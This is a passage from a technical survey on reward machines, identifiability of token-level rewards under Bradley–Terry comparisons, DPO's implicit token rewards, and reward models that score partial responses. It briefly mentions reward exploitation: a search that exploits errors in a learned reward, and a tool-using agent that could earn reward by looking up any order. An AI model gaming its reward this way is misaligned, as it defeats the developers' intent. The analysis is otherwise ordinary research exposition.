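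The extra power enlarges the state space, because the state in the product construction now includes the contents of the stack. If each of 20 steps adds one of two symbols, there are 2,097,151 possible stacks, exactly the size of the prefix tree for 20 letters, because a stack that keeps everything distinguishes every prefix. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also study policies that are given only the top k symbols. In the maze, the top symbol is enough because it gives the next move. With two symbols, that leaves three cases to learn (either symbol, or an empty stack). They provide a test for whether a given k is enough, and train agents on several tasks of this kind.

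Many qualities of a good answer need a different kind of memory. To penalize an answer that contradicts itself, for example, the machine would have to remember which claims the answer has already made. With 30 possible yes-or-no claims there are over a billion combinations, even if each claim is either made or not and can never be withdrawn. A stack does not help, since a contradiction can involve any earlier claim, not just the latest. A neural network stores the claims in its internal vectors and compares them approximately, but nobody can then list its states or replay an experience from each of them.

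### Learning the machine from rewards

When nobody can write the reward machine, an agent can try to infer it from experience. A common approach is to look for the smallest machine that reproduces every reward seen so far, and to enlarge it whenever a new trace contradicts it. This works badly if the rewards are noisy. Two identical traces may then have different rewards, so no machine fits both, or the machine may keep growing to fit the noise.

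Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, let each transition give a random reward with its own average. A machine is consistent with the data if every observed reward lies within a known distance ε of the average for its transition. Their method learned the best policy on both a mining task, where the agent fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a fluctuating price, and a farming task with the steps plant, water, harvest and sell. An earlier method that assumes exact rewards kept proposing larger machines until it ran out of time. A simpler way to handle noisy rewards, repeating each surprising trace and averaging the results, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the agent repeated trajectories too rarely to collect even five samples.

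A sequence-level reward model is a better source of labels than these environments in one respect. It gives the same text the same score every time, and one can query it on as many texts as the budget allows. But its scores are graded, and if almost every response gets a slightly different score, a machine that reproduces them exactly needs almost as many states as there are responses. The tolerance ε could help by letting a small machine match the scores approximately. The machine would still need an event vocabulary, and the solver would have to handle far longer and more varied traces than those of a miner on a grid.

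The human judgements behind the score fit the method less well, because it was designed for sensors with a known margin of error. Corazza and colleagues assume that noise never completely hides the difference between two averages. Suppose each judgement is recorded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A response that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 70% of the time then both produce 0s and 1s, so ε must be at least 0.5. A single transition with an average of 0.5 is consistent with both responses, so the assumption fails.

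### States that recur

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with replay reaches an optimal policy if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. But long prefixes almost never recur on the prefix tree.

Replay also has a more basic problem there. The prefix aa already determines that the machine is in caveat. Replaying the next step from failure would describe a string that begins with both aa and b. The calculation is valid, but the learner will never encounter such a string. Replay helps only when the environment's state omits history that the machine stores, and a prefix already contains the full history.

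A language model cannot replace the prefix with the machine state, because it needs the words so far to continue the sentence. The KL penalty also depends on the whole prefix, because the token probabilities it compares do. So even if a four-state machine reproduced the score exactly, the score minus the penalty would still depend on all the text. In the two-letter example, this problem disappears and the nine pairs of position and machine state are enough if the reference model always picks both letters equally often, but no useful language model chooses its words that way.

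The machine can still compute rewards. The model can keep reading the whole prefix while an automaton tracks events and outputs a reward when it changes state. This loses the smaller state space, along with replay, but rewards can still arrive before the response ends.

### Whether a network learns the machine's state by itself

A network that reads the whole history could in principle infer the machine's state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether training on a final reward teaches a network to do this. In the experiments, chance decides at each step whether the agent or a random process emits the next symbol. Each symbol moves a hidden automaton to its next state, and the agent earns 1 if the last state is an accepting one and 0 otherwise. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it is rewarded only at the end, much like a language model with a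 sequence-level reward.

Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can compute the best possible success rate and report the agent's result as a fraction of it. He can also train a linear classifier, or probe, to read the true state from the network's internal vectors. Together, these measurements distinguish an agent that doesn't encode the state from one that encodes it but still performs badly. As a control, he trained the same kind of small recurrent network directly on the correct states. It learned them perfectly, so any failure in the main experiments came from learning from reward rather than from a lack of capacity.

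The training algorithm made a large difference. On parity, a task that required an even number of 1s, random play reached 0.67 of the best possible result, a simple policy-gradient method reached 0.66, and PPO reached 0.79. On another task, where the symbols had to spell a binary number divisible by three, the figures were 0.48, 0.51 and 0.96, and only PPO's network held much information about the state. Five times as much training raised the simple method to 0.95 on divisibility by three but left it at the level of random play on parity.

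Allchin traces much of the difficulty to automata in which no symbol merges two states. In parity, for example, a 1 swaps odd and even and a 0 leaves them alone, so changing any one symbol changes the final state. In 153 newly generated automata, PPO failed to produce a readable state for 86 of the 103 that never merge states, but also for 20 of the 50 others.

He suggests that the difficulty lies in assigning credit to early choices. If one later symbol in the parity task is random, the final count is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the agent chose before, so the reward gives no information about the early choice. When the agent controls half the steps and its later choices ignore what came before, the bound on the learning signal for an early parity choice halves with each further step, falling to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. An agent that reacts to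 later symbols can escape this, so the argument explains why learning is slow to start but does not prove it impossible. Rewarding each step by the change in the best achievable success rate largely removed the problem, but this requires knowing the automaton.

The two-letter machine belongs to the easier class because the letter a merges two states, leading to caveat from both start and caveat. The automata that Allchin derived from seven real process logs, including purchasing, loan applications and hospital billing, also belong to this class, and agents learned all seven. A 20-state automaton for the check digit in product barcodes never merges states, and the network's state stayed unreadable in that case. Ordinary workflows may therefore be learnable from a final reward where exact running totals are not. However, seven logs is a small sample, and the derived automata simplify the underlying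 processes.

More frequent rewards help only if they are given for the right behavior. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find and remember an invisible path. With a reward only at the end, two of the memory networks tested succeeded 16% and 17% of the time. Adding a small reward for each step forward along the path raised this to 75% and 67%. When the extra reward was for returning to known squares instead, success fell to 7% and 2%. That second reward was also much smaller, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of which behavior was rewarded, but it does show that frequent rewards alone are not enough.

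### Automaton rewards for language models

Allchin also trained Qwen2.5 language models on an automaton's final reward. He presented the symbols to them as the inputs and outputs of a tool, hid the rule, and had them answer with a single token and no written reasoning. PPO raised the reward on a workflow in which the agent must log in, fetch something and submit it. Training for 300 rounds brought no improvement on divisibility by five in any of three runs, even with only eight symbols.

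In the divisibility-by-seven task, Allchin let the model control 80% of the symbols, and a policy that remembers only the latest symbol could reach 0.71 of the best possible reward. Five of six runs with the 3-billion-parameter model reached about the maximum, but four of these then fell below the level of random play and the fifth fell to a middling score. In two of those four models, the probe could still read the state well, so the models had kept the information but stopped using it properly. Tracking the state is therefore not enough for good behaviour. These are small feasibility tests with older models, and a model allowed to write out its reasoning could keep the count in its text.

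*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to generate reward machines for other reinforcement learning agents, so a human expert no longer has to design the automaton. This works best where the events are already well defined.

Reward machines suit tool use by language-model agents. For example, a customer-service agent might have to verify a customer's identity, then look up the order, and only then issue a refund. The log of tool calls supplies the events, and a machine with a few states can track them however long the conversation gets. A refund before the identity check moves the machine to a failure state. The designer has to define the events carefully, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by looking up any order at all. Reward machines work equally well for document formats with required sections in a fixed order, and nested formats suit a machine with a stack.

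An ordinary program could check the finished log and give the same total reward, but a reward machine also identifies the step at which the outcome was settled. Suppose the agent issues the refund too early, on its fourth call, and then writes ten polite messages. A final check assigns 0 to the whole episode, while the machine identifies the fourth call as the mistake.

Helpfulness and tone offer no such events. People can say which of two replies is kinder, but nobody has a list of detectable events from which an automaton could compute the answer. An AI judge labelling each sentence as kind or unkind would often need the whole text, because kindness often depends on what the reader has just said and on how the sentences work together. The labelling function would then be another sequence-level reward model, making the automaton redundant. A developer can still add a reward machine's score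 for following the refund procedure to a learned score for the wording, but the learned score remains as dependent on history as before.

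## What comparisons of whole responses can and cannot determine

When nobody can list the events that make a reply helpful, developers have to infer its score from people's choices between replies. This section is about identifiability, meaning what an unlimited supply of such choices would determine. The choices would determine the scores of complete responses almost entirely, but many different assignments of rewards to individual tokens would fit the same choices.

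### The scores of complete responses

Suppose people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and compare every pair of responses to a prompt many times. If y₁ wins a share p of its comparisons with y₂, then

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

In the two-letter example, aab beats baa 73.1% of the time, so their scores differ by 1. The string aab beats aba half the time, so their scores are equal. Comparing seven of the strings with the eighth gives seven score differences, which determine all eight scores up to a constant added to all of them.

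Comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, because no comparison links responses to different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), call two scores equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent scores also have the same best model under the KL penalty, because adding f(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) in the closed form for q by exp( f(x) / β ), which cancels.

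The sizes of the gaps come entirely from the raters' inconsistency. A rater who never made a mistake would pick aab over baa every time, whether the scores were 1 and 0 or 100 and 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons therefore carry more information than perfect ones. But recovering the gap sizes correctly depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If raters make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than the logistic curve implies, the fitted gaps will be too large, however much data there is. Comparisons also can't distinguish large gaps judged by careless raters from small gaps judged by careful ones. This matters for RLHF because the best model depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

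### Different token rewards with the same totals

Now suppose each token has its own reward, R(s, k) for adding token k to prefix s, and people's choices depend on the total over the response. If two token rewards R and R′ predict the same choices for one prompt, their totals must differ by the same constant c for every complete response. Let D(s, k) = R′(s, k) − R(s, k).

Exactly one path on the prefix tree leads to each prefix s. Add up D along that path and call the sum Φ(s). One more token k adds D(s, k) to the sum, so

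R′(s, k) = R(s, k) + Φ(s followed by k) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in a function Φ of the state, called the potential. The intermediate values of Φ cancel over a whole response, leaving c. Conversely, shaping the token rewards with any Φ that is 0 at the prompt and c at every complete response leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the token rewards up to potential shaping of this kind.

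A robot can reach the same corridor by two routes, so Φ is well defined there only if the sums along both routes agree. They agree because both routes can continue in the same way, and the total for each completed route must differ by c. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result with a similar argument.

The two-letter tree has 14 steps and therefore 14 token rewards. Comparisons supply seven gaps, which leaves seven numbers free: the constant c and the values of Φ at the six unfinished strings a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. One can therefore set all six rewards for the first and second letters to any values and still match every comparison by adjusting the rewards for the third letter. The table gives three possibilities for two of the strings.

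| Token rewards | Letters of aab | Letters of bab |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Change in the average score | 0.375, −0.25, 0.5 | −0.375, 0, 0 |
| Bonus for opening with b, cancelled at the end | 0, 0, 1 | 5, 0, −5 |

The second row uses the average scores described earlier, for a reference model that picks both letters equally often. In every row, the total for aab is 1 higher than the total for bab, and the gap between any other two strings is also the same in all three rows. No comparison of finished strings could therefore distinguish the rows, even though the third gives a large reward for the letter that ruins the reply.

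Comparisons of whole responses leave one number free for every unfinished prefix, which is enough to make every reward before the last token arbitrary. This holds even when the free numbers are a small share of all the token rewards. With A possible tokens at each step, the share is 1/A, which is half with two tokens and one in 100,000 with a realistic vocabulary.

### Invariances of data and of applications

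Skalse and colleagues offer a general way to decide whether such ambiguity is a problem. They treat a kind of data as a function that maps a reward to the unlimited data it would produce. If two rewards produce the same data, no learning algorithm can tell them apart. The data are sufficient for an application, such as finding the best policy, if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in that application.

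Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping in which the potential is zero at final states and has the same value k at all starting states. The other is any change to the rewards of steps that no episode can reach. The proof is for a finite set of states and discounted rewards, but the derivation on the prefix tree gives the same result for undiscounted responses of limited length.

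Their single constant k requires comparisons between episodes with different starting states. In RLHF, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate free constant for each prompt.

Exact scores would remove only the uncertainty about the constants. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner that sees the exact return of every complete episode still can't rule out potential shaping if the potential is zero at the start. In the two-letter example, this learner knows eight totals, but six numbers can still be chosen freely. Even a perfect sequence-level reward model, queried on every possible response, would therefore not determine how to divide each response's score among its tokens.

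### Short fragments in control

Control researchers often ask people to compare short fragments of behaviour, which can start in many states. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare all possible fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, their choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with an empty fragment reveals that step's reward.

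When raters compare fragments of a robot's movement, the usual method assumes that the fragments have equal length, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Adding the same constant to every step's reward therefore changes no predicted choice. In the two-letter example, comparing single steps would determine 13 of the 14 numbers, while comparing complete strings would determine seven.

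The remaining constant can still change which behaviour is optimal when episodes vary in length. If a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal, adding two points per step means it gains a point per step and scores highest by never arriving. For a language model, an extra 0.01 per token would add five points to a response of 500 tokens. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reduces this ambiguity by adding more pairs of fragments, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

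These results also assume that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, the first fragment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards, yet most people would prefer the second.

They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a fragment fall short of the best available ones. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return after taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The regret of a fragment is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps. In their grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did and led to policies that better matched people's interests.

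Suppose the two-letter score comes entirely at the end. Opening with a or b then gives an immediate reward of zero, but opening with b has a regret of 1 because no reply that starts this way can succeed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the learning algorithm assumes they add up rewards. The algorithm learns the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). In the example, this is −1 for the letter that makes success impossible (an opening b or a third a after aa) and 0 for every other letter. This divides credit sensibly and differs from the end-only reward by potential shaping.

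Comparisons of whole responses can't show whether people judge by reward or by regret. The regret of a complete response is V\*(x) − r(x, y), and V\*(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so the two theories predict the same choices. Knox and colleagues note that this holds whenever two fragments start in the same state, reach final states and contain only actions with fixed results.

One remedy is to ask people to compare fragments of text, but people find unfinished text hard to compare, and most preference datasets include no such comparisons (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, 2024).

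### Scores for unfinished text

Rashid and colleagues study methods that leave the language model unchanged and use a reward model to steer it during generation. In the notation used here, each candidate token k after prefix s gets the weight

ρ(k | s) · exp( r(s followed by k) / β ).

The reward model has to score unfinished text at every step but the last. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses can assign any value to unfinished ones. They write the score of a prefix as the sum of its token rewards and observe that the scores of complete responses give too few equations to determine the individual token rewards.

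In their example, a reward model gives zero to every token except the last, so the steered model behaves exactly like the reference model until the final token. In the two-letter example, with β = 1 and a reference model that picks both letters equally often, steering only the final token raises the chance of a good reply from 37.5% to 43%. The best model under the KL penalty reaches 62%, mostly by opening with a caveat more often.

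The theorem describes what the training loss permits. A real network applies the same weights to finished and unfinished text, so its scores for prefixes won't be random, but only measurement can establish how useful they are.

Rashid and colleagues instead train on prefixes. If y⁺ beat y⁻, they count each prefix of y⁺ as beating the corresponding prefix of y⁻. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefix scores should equal the log-odds that a response with the first opening beats a response with the second. If the same reference model writes the training strings, strings that open with a beat strings that open with b in 67% of comparisons, which gives a gap of 0.72. If the training strings always continued an opening a with b, the figure would be 73% and the gap 1. The extra labels determine the prefix scores that whole-response comparisons leave free, but these scores depend on the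 source of the responses, just as a value function depends on the policy.

This relation need not be exact, even for a sufficiently expressive reward model, although Rashid and colleagues state that it is. In the same example, strings that begin with ab beat those that begin with ba 73.1% of the time, so the scores of the two prefixes should differ by 1. But ab beats aa 61.6% of the time, and aa beats ba at the same rate, which gives gaps that add up to only 0.94. The error is small here, but one score per prefix can't match all three rates, because averages of Bradley–Terry probabilities need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

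### The token rewards inside DPO

DPO trains on whole responses, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the trained model also defines a reward for each token, β log( π(k | s) / ρ(k | s) ). The DPO loss uses only the sums of these rewards over complete responses. For the best model they satisfy

β log( π(k | s) / ρ(k | s) ) = R(s, k) + V(s followed by k) − V(s),

where V(s) is the highest expected return from s after subtracting the KL penalty. So DPO selects the version of R whose potential is the optimal value function. If the only reward is the final score, V(s) equals the earlier U(s) for every unfinished prefix and 0 for every complete response.

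DPO can make this selection because a language model's next-token probabilities must add up to one. Writing M(s, k) for DPO's token reward, this means that

Σₖ ρ(k | s) · exp( M(s, k) / β ) = 1

after every unfinished prefix s. The two-letter example has seven unfinished prefixes, including the empty one, so there are seven equations for the seven free numbers. The original DPO paper contains the same idea for whole responses, where one equation per prompt fixes the constant. Xie and colleagues extend the token-level result to any decision process in which actions have fixed results.

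With β at 1 and the same reference model as before, the token rewards for aab are 0.33, −0.21 and 0.38, and those for bab are −0.50, 0 and 0. DPO thus correctly assigns the penalty for bab to its first letter. But the token rewards depend on the reference model as well as the score. If the reference model picks a 90% of the time, the reward for an opening a is only 0.02, although people's choices between strings stay the same.

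These values also assume a perfect fit to unlimited comparisons. With real data, how the network generalises also affects how it divides credit. *From r to Q* illustrates this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, in which the experimenters changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave low rewards to the wrong details, while the other tokens' rewards changed little. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging example, in which DPO penalised several wrong tokens but otherwise gave nearly uniform rewards. Individual examples can't establish how reliable the division is.

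The 2024 paper also applies the token rewards to search. With the best model, searching for a likely continuation is equivalent to searching for one with a high penalised return. In a test on 256 Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points compared with keeping only one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, probably because the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

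### Learning token preferences from response labels

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) criticises the sequence-level Bradley–Terry model for ignoring preferences between partial responses. Token-level methods can have the same limitation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) notes that token-level DPO still optimises a single margin between two responses and sums only KL terms over the tokens.

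Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, change the preference model itself. They assume that at each position t, the winning response's token beats the losing response's token with probability

pₜ = σ( S(s⁺, k⁺) − S(s⁻, k⁻) ),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two prefixes, k⁺ and k⁻ are the next tokens, and S is a token score based on expected final reward under the reference model. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the training objective includes a weight that corrects for one prefix already being better than the other. One version of the method learns this correction with a small extra network, and another estimates it from KL divergences.

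The people who supplied the data compared whole responses, not individual tokens. Nguyen and colleagues apply the response's label at every position, much as Rashid and colleagues do with prefixes, and this added assumption removes the ambiguity. If a response wins despite a wrong second sentence, the tokens in that sentence are also labeled as preferred, and only other comparisons can correct the mistake. The objective also stops at the end of the shorter response, so it gives no direct credit for a useful warning at the end of a longer one.

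Their link between token choices and response choices is hard to defend as a description of how people choose. They set the probability that one response beats another equal to the product of the token comparison probabilities, p₁ · p₂ · …. For aab and aaa, which share their first two letters, the first two factors are 0.5 and the third is 0.73. The formula therefore gives aab an 18% chance of beating aaa and aaa a 7% chance of beating aab, even though one of them has to win. The product makes more sense as the chance that every token comparison favours aab. Dividing it by the chance that all the comparisons agree, in either direction, gives 73%, the same as the ordinary model. But this turns the formula back into a Bradley–Terry model of summed token scores, which brings back the ambiguity.

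Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently flexible model reaches the best policy for choosing each token. "Best" here means best if the reference model writes the rest of the response. In the two-letter example, this policy opens with a caveat 68% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary RLHF optimum, so the two goals differ slightly.

The method still works well. Averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the better version scored 60.95 with Mistral 7B, compared with 59.30 for DPO and 59.66 for the best competing method. With Llama 3 8B it scored 70.50, against 66.24 for DPO and 67.91 for the best competitor. The assumption may therefore be useful for training even if people don't choose this way. Benchmarks that mark final answers can't show whether the learned token preferences are correct.

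### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does not change which model is best in ordinary RLHF. The objective J depends on the total score and the KL penalty, and potential shaping changes the total by the same amount for every response to a prompt. All three rows of the earlier table therefore lead to the same best model, even the one that rewards a bad opening. They can differ greatly in how fast training reaches that model, and methods that divide a final score among tokens take advantage of this.

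The constants can also affect training without changing its goal. Rafailov and colleagues note in the original DPO paper that an unadjusted constant can make policy-gradient estimates noisy. If every response to a prompt scores about 100, REINFORCE strongly reinforces whatever the model writes, and the small score differences between good and bad responses are hard to detect.

The shaping terms cancel only if training counts the whole response at full weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per letter, the bonus row of the table gives bab a return of 5 − 5 × 0.81 = 0.95 and aab a return of 0.81, so the bad string now has the higher return. A length limit that cuts off a response before its last token has a similar effect, because the return then includes the early bonus but not the later penalty that would cancel it.

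Comparing scores across prompts is also unsafe. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 2 to a bug fix, the comparisons it was trained on don't show that the poem is better. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 2.5 as training data may be selecting prompts with high constants. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the average score for each prompt from the scores of its responses.

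Comparisons between responses to different prompts could link the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It also proves that, if scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, the average score gap is larger between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt, which should make the comparisons easier to judge. In principle, 999 suitable comparisons would reduce 1,000 constants to one. However, people would have to judge the responses on a common scale, and a rater comparing a poem with a bug fix may choose the poem only because they prefer poems.

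Token rewards are least reliable as explanations. If a developer colours each token by its DPO reward to find out which sentence people disliked, the colours will also reflect the reference model and β. It is safer to change one sentence and score the complete response again, because the difference in score between two complete responses to the same prompt does not depend on any free parameter. Changing bab to aab raises the score by 1, so the opening matters there, but changing baa to aaa leaves the score at 0 because a caveat at the start does not help a reply that never gives an instruction.

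## Reading step scores from a model trained on totals

A reward model trained only on complete responses still outputs a score for half a response. In theory, comparisons of whole responses do not determine that score, but it may still be informative in practice. Control researchers faced the same problem with recurrent reward models, which process an episode one step at a time and are trained on its total reward. Their experiments, like recent ones on language models, suggest that a model can score whole episodes accurately and still score partial ones unreliably.

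### A reward with a hidden memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, consider an evaluator who watches an agent from start to finish, so that earlier events can change the judgement of later ones. They write the return as

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here h is a hidden memory, δ updates it after every step, and R gives a reward that can depend on it. The memory can represent a fact about the environment that the state leaves out, or something in the evaluator's mind. A reward machine has the same structure but uses a finite set of states and a list of events that somebody usually has to supply. In this model, a network instead learns what to store in memory from raw states and actions. Training fits R, δ and the initial memory together by minimising the squared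 error between predicted and actual returns.

The networks use a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a vector forward and updates it at each step. Early and colleagues compare four designs:

- The memoryless model predicts a reward from each state and action alone and adds the rewards up. This is the usual assumption in control.
- The final-state model runs the LSTM to the end of the episode and predicts the return from the last memory vector.
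- The summing model predicts a reward from the memory vector at every step and adds the rewards up.
- The summing model with a shortcut also passes the current step directly to the output layers, so the memory only has to hold the past.

The final-state model doesn't output step rewards, so Early and colleagues recover them afterwards. They apply the output layers to the memory after every step to get predicted returns g₁, g₂ and so on, then use the differences gₜ − gₜ₋₁ as step rewards, with g₀ set to 0. These differences always add up to the final prediction, even if the intermediate predictions are wrong. In the two-letter example, a final-state model might output 5 after a, −3 after ab and 1 after aba. The step rewards are 5, −8 and 4, which add up to 1, but the training loss never penalizes the first two outputs.

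### The same parts in a language model

A standard sequence-level reward model is a final-state model with attention in place of recurrence.

| Part | Final-state model in control | Sequence-level reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input at each step | state and action | token |
| Memory | one vector, updated from the previous one | a vector at each token, which can draw on all earlier tokens |
| Output | layers applied to the last memory vector | linear layer applied to the last token's vector |
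| Training label | return of an episode | which of two responses won |
| Step reward | difference between successive outputs | difference between successive outputs |

An LSTM must store the relevant past in a fixed-size vector, which had only two entries in the main experiments. Attention avoids this limit because the network can access every earlier token. In both designs, the vector at a given step depends only on the episode so far, so applying the output layer to it gives a score for the unfinished episode.

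DPO corresponds to the summing model because its loss depends on a sum of token rewards. RLHF differs from control most in its labels, since a single comparison contains much less information than an exact return. Early and colleagues leave learning from comparisons to future work.

### Accurate totals with poor step rewards

Early and colleagues tested the designs on five tasks whose rewards depend on hidden information. In Key, an agent that sees only its own position gains a point for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step in the treasure zone up to step 50 and gains a point for each step there afterward. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side, and in Charger, the zone's reward depends on how long the agent has charged. In the fifth task, a lunar lander must land, wait and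 take off again to hover. The researchers used programmed reward functions to generate the labels and trained each design ten times per task.

The table gives mean squared errors for the Key task and for Dial, a preliminary test without an agent. Each item in a Dial sequence turns a hidden dial and contains a number, and the reward is that number times the dial's current setting.

| Model | Key: return | Key: step reward | Dial: return | Dial: step reward |
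|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| Final-state | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| Summing | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| Summing with shortcut | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

On the Key task, the final-state model predicts returns best, though its lead is within the margin of error. Its step error is about ten times that of the model with the shortcut and only slightly lower than that of the memoryless model. This average is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.008, so one or two bad runs may account for most of it. The result is better evidence that the differences are unreliable than that they are always bad. On Dial, the final-state model is clearly worse on both measures.

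A model that sums step rewards to predict the return can still get the individual rewards wrong. For example, it could count the points earned and assign them all to the last step. In the Key task, however, a model that remembers only whether the agent has the key can't do this. If two episodes differ only in their last step, the difference between their returns is the difference between the rewards for those two steps. Since the last step can happen anywhere, with or without the key, and all episodes have the same length, the returns determine every step's reward. Delaying rewards would require extra memory, which training does not encourage the model to develop. By contrast, a prefix of a response always contains everything up to that point, so the returns of complete responses don't determine when rewards are assigned.

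The summing models also tolerated errors in the labels. Early and colleagues swapped some of the returns between episodes. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the model with the shortcut did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. Errors in real judgements may be less random than these swaps.

### Why the agent needed the memory too

To learn these tasks, an agent needs information about its history as well as a learned reward function. At a given position in the Key task, the best move is towards the key if the agent does not have it and towards the treasure if it does. An agent that sees only its position can't tell whether it has the key, even with a perfect reward function. Early and colleagues therefore gave the agent the reward model's memory vector along with its position, which makes the reward Markovian in the same way as adding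 a reward machine's state does.

Agents that received the true rewards but no information about the hidden state did badly. Agents trained with the shortcut model's rewards and memory came closest to those given both the true rewards and the true hidden state, and did better than them on Timer and the lunar lander. Only agents with the shortcut model reliably learned to hover on the lander task. The reward-model errors for the lander cover only the best five of ten training runs, because many of the others got stuck.

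A language model does not need this addition because its input already includes the prefix, which contains all the information the reward model uses to compute its internal vectors. The language model still has to learn which parts of the prefix matter.

### How well ordinary reward models judge half a response

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models of several sizes on Skywork's preference dataset and tested them on held-out pairs. The ordinary models identified the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time from complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time from the first half of each response. On the half responses, five of the seven models were within about two points of chance.

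Ordinary training uses the output layer only at the last token. The vectors at earlier tokens have to help predict the final score, but they can store the relevant information in any form, so the output layer need not produce a sensible number when applied to them.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for dialogue data from Anthropic. Its reward models gave the winning response's prefix the higher score 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. A fair benchmark for these figures is below 100%, because the opening words often give no clue to which response is better, and Nikulkov's ordinary reward model reached only 72% on complete responses from the same source.

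### Training prefixes to predict the final score

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the network and the data and adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. Write sₖ for the prefix after k tokens and r(sₖ) for the output there. The terms are

lookahead: Σₖ ( r(sₖ) − r(x, y) )²

smoothness: Σₖ ( r(sₖ₋₁) − r(sₖ) )².

The lookahead term pulls every prefix score towards the score of the complete response, and the smoothness term pulls each prefix score towards the next one. Both terms treat the later score as a fixed target, so they move only the earlier score. Without a fixed target, training could also reduce the loss by pulling the final score towards a poor early guess. In the tests, this made final accuracy fall faster as either term's weight increased.

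The prediction that minimizes squared error is an average. In the two-letter example, if a model picks both letters equally often, the lookahead term for the prefix a is smallest at the average final score, 0.75. The smoothness term works one letter at a time and gives the same answer, because the scores for aa and ab, 0.5 and 1, also average 0.75. The prefix scores then form a value function.

The two terms correspond to the two standard ways of learning a value function. Monte Carlo learning compares each prediction with the final outcome, while temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction. Both terms also remove the ambiguity in token rewards by using the average final score as the potential. The difference r(sₖ) − r(sₖ₋₁) then measures how much a token changed the expected final score.

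The table shows the percentage of winners each model picked, first from complete responses and then from their first halves. The DPO column is for a reward model that adds up token rewards.

| Base model | Ordinary | DPO | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
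| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

The DPO results resemble those on the Key task. A model that adds up token rewards is much better than an ordinary model at judging half-finished responses, but somewhat worse at judging complete ones. The two added terms largely remove this trade-off for the bigger models. For the two smallest models, DPO is still clearly better at judging half-finished responses.

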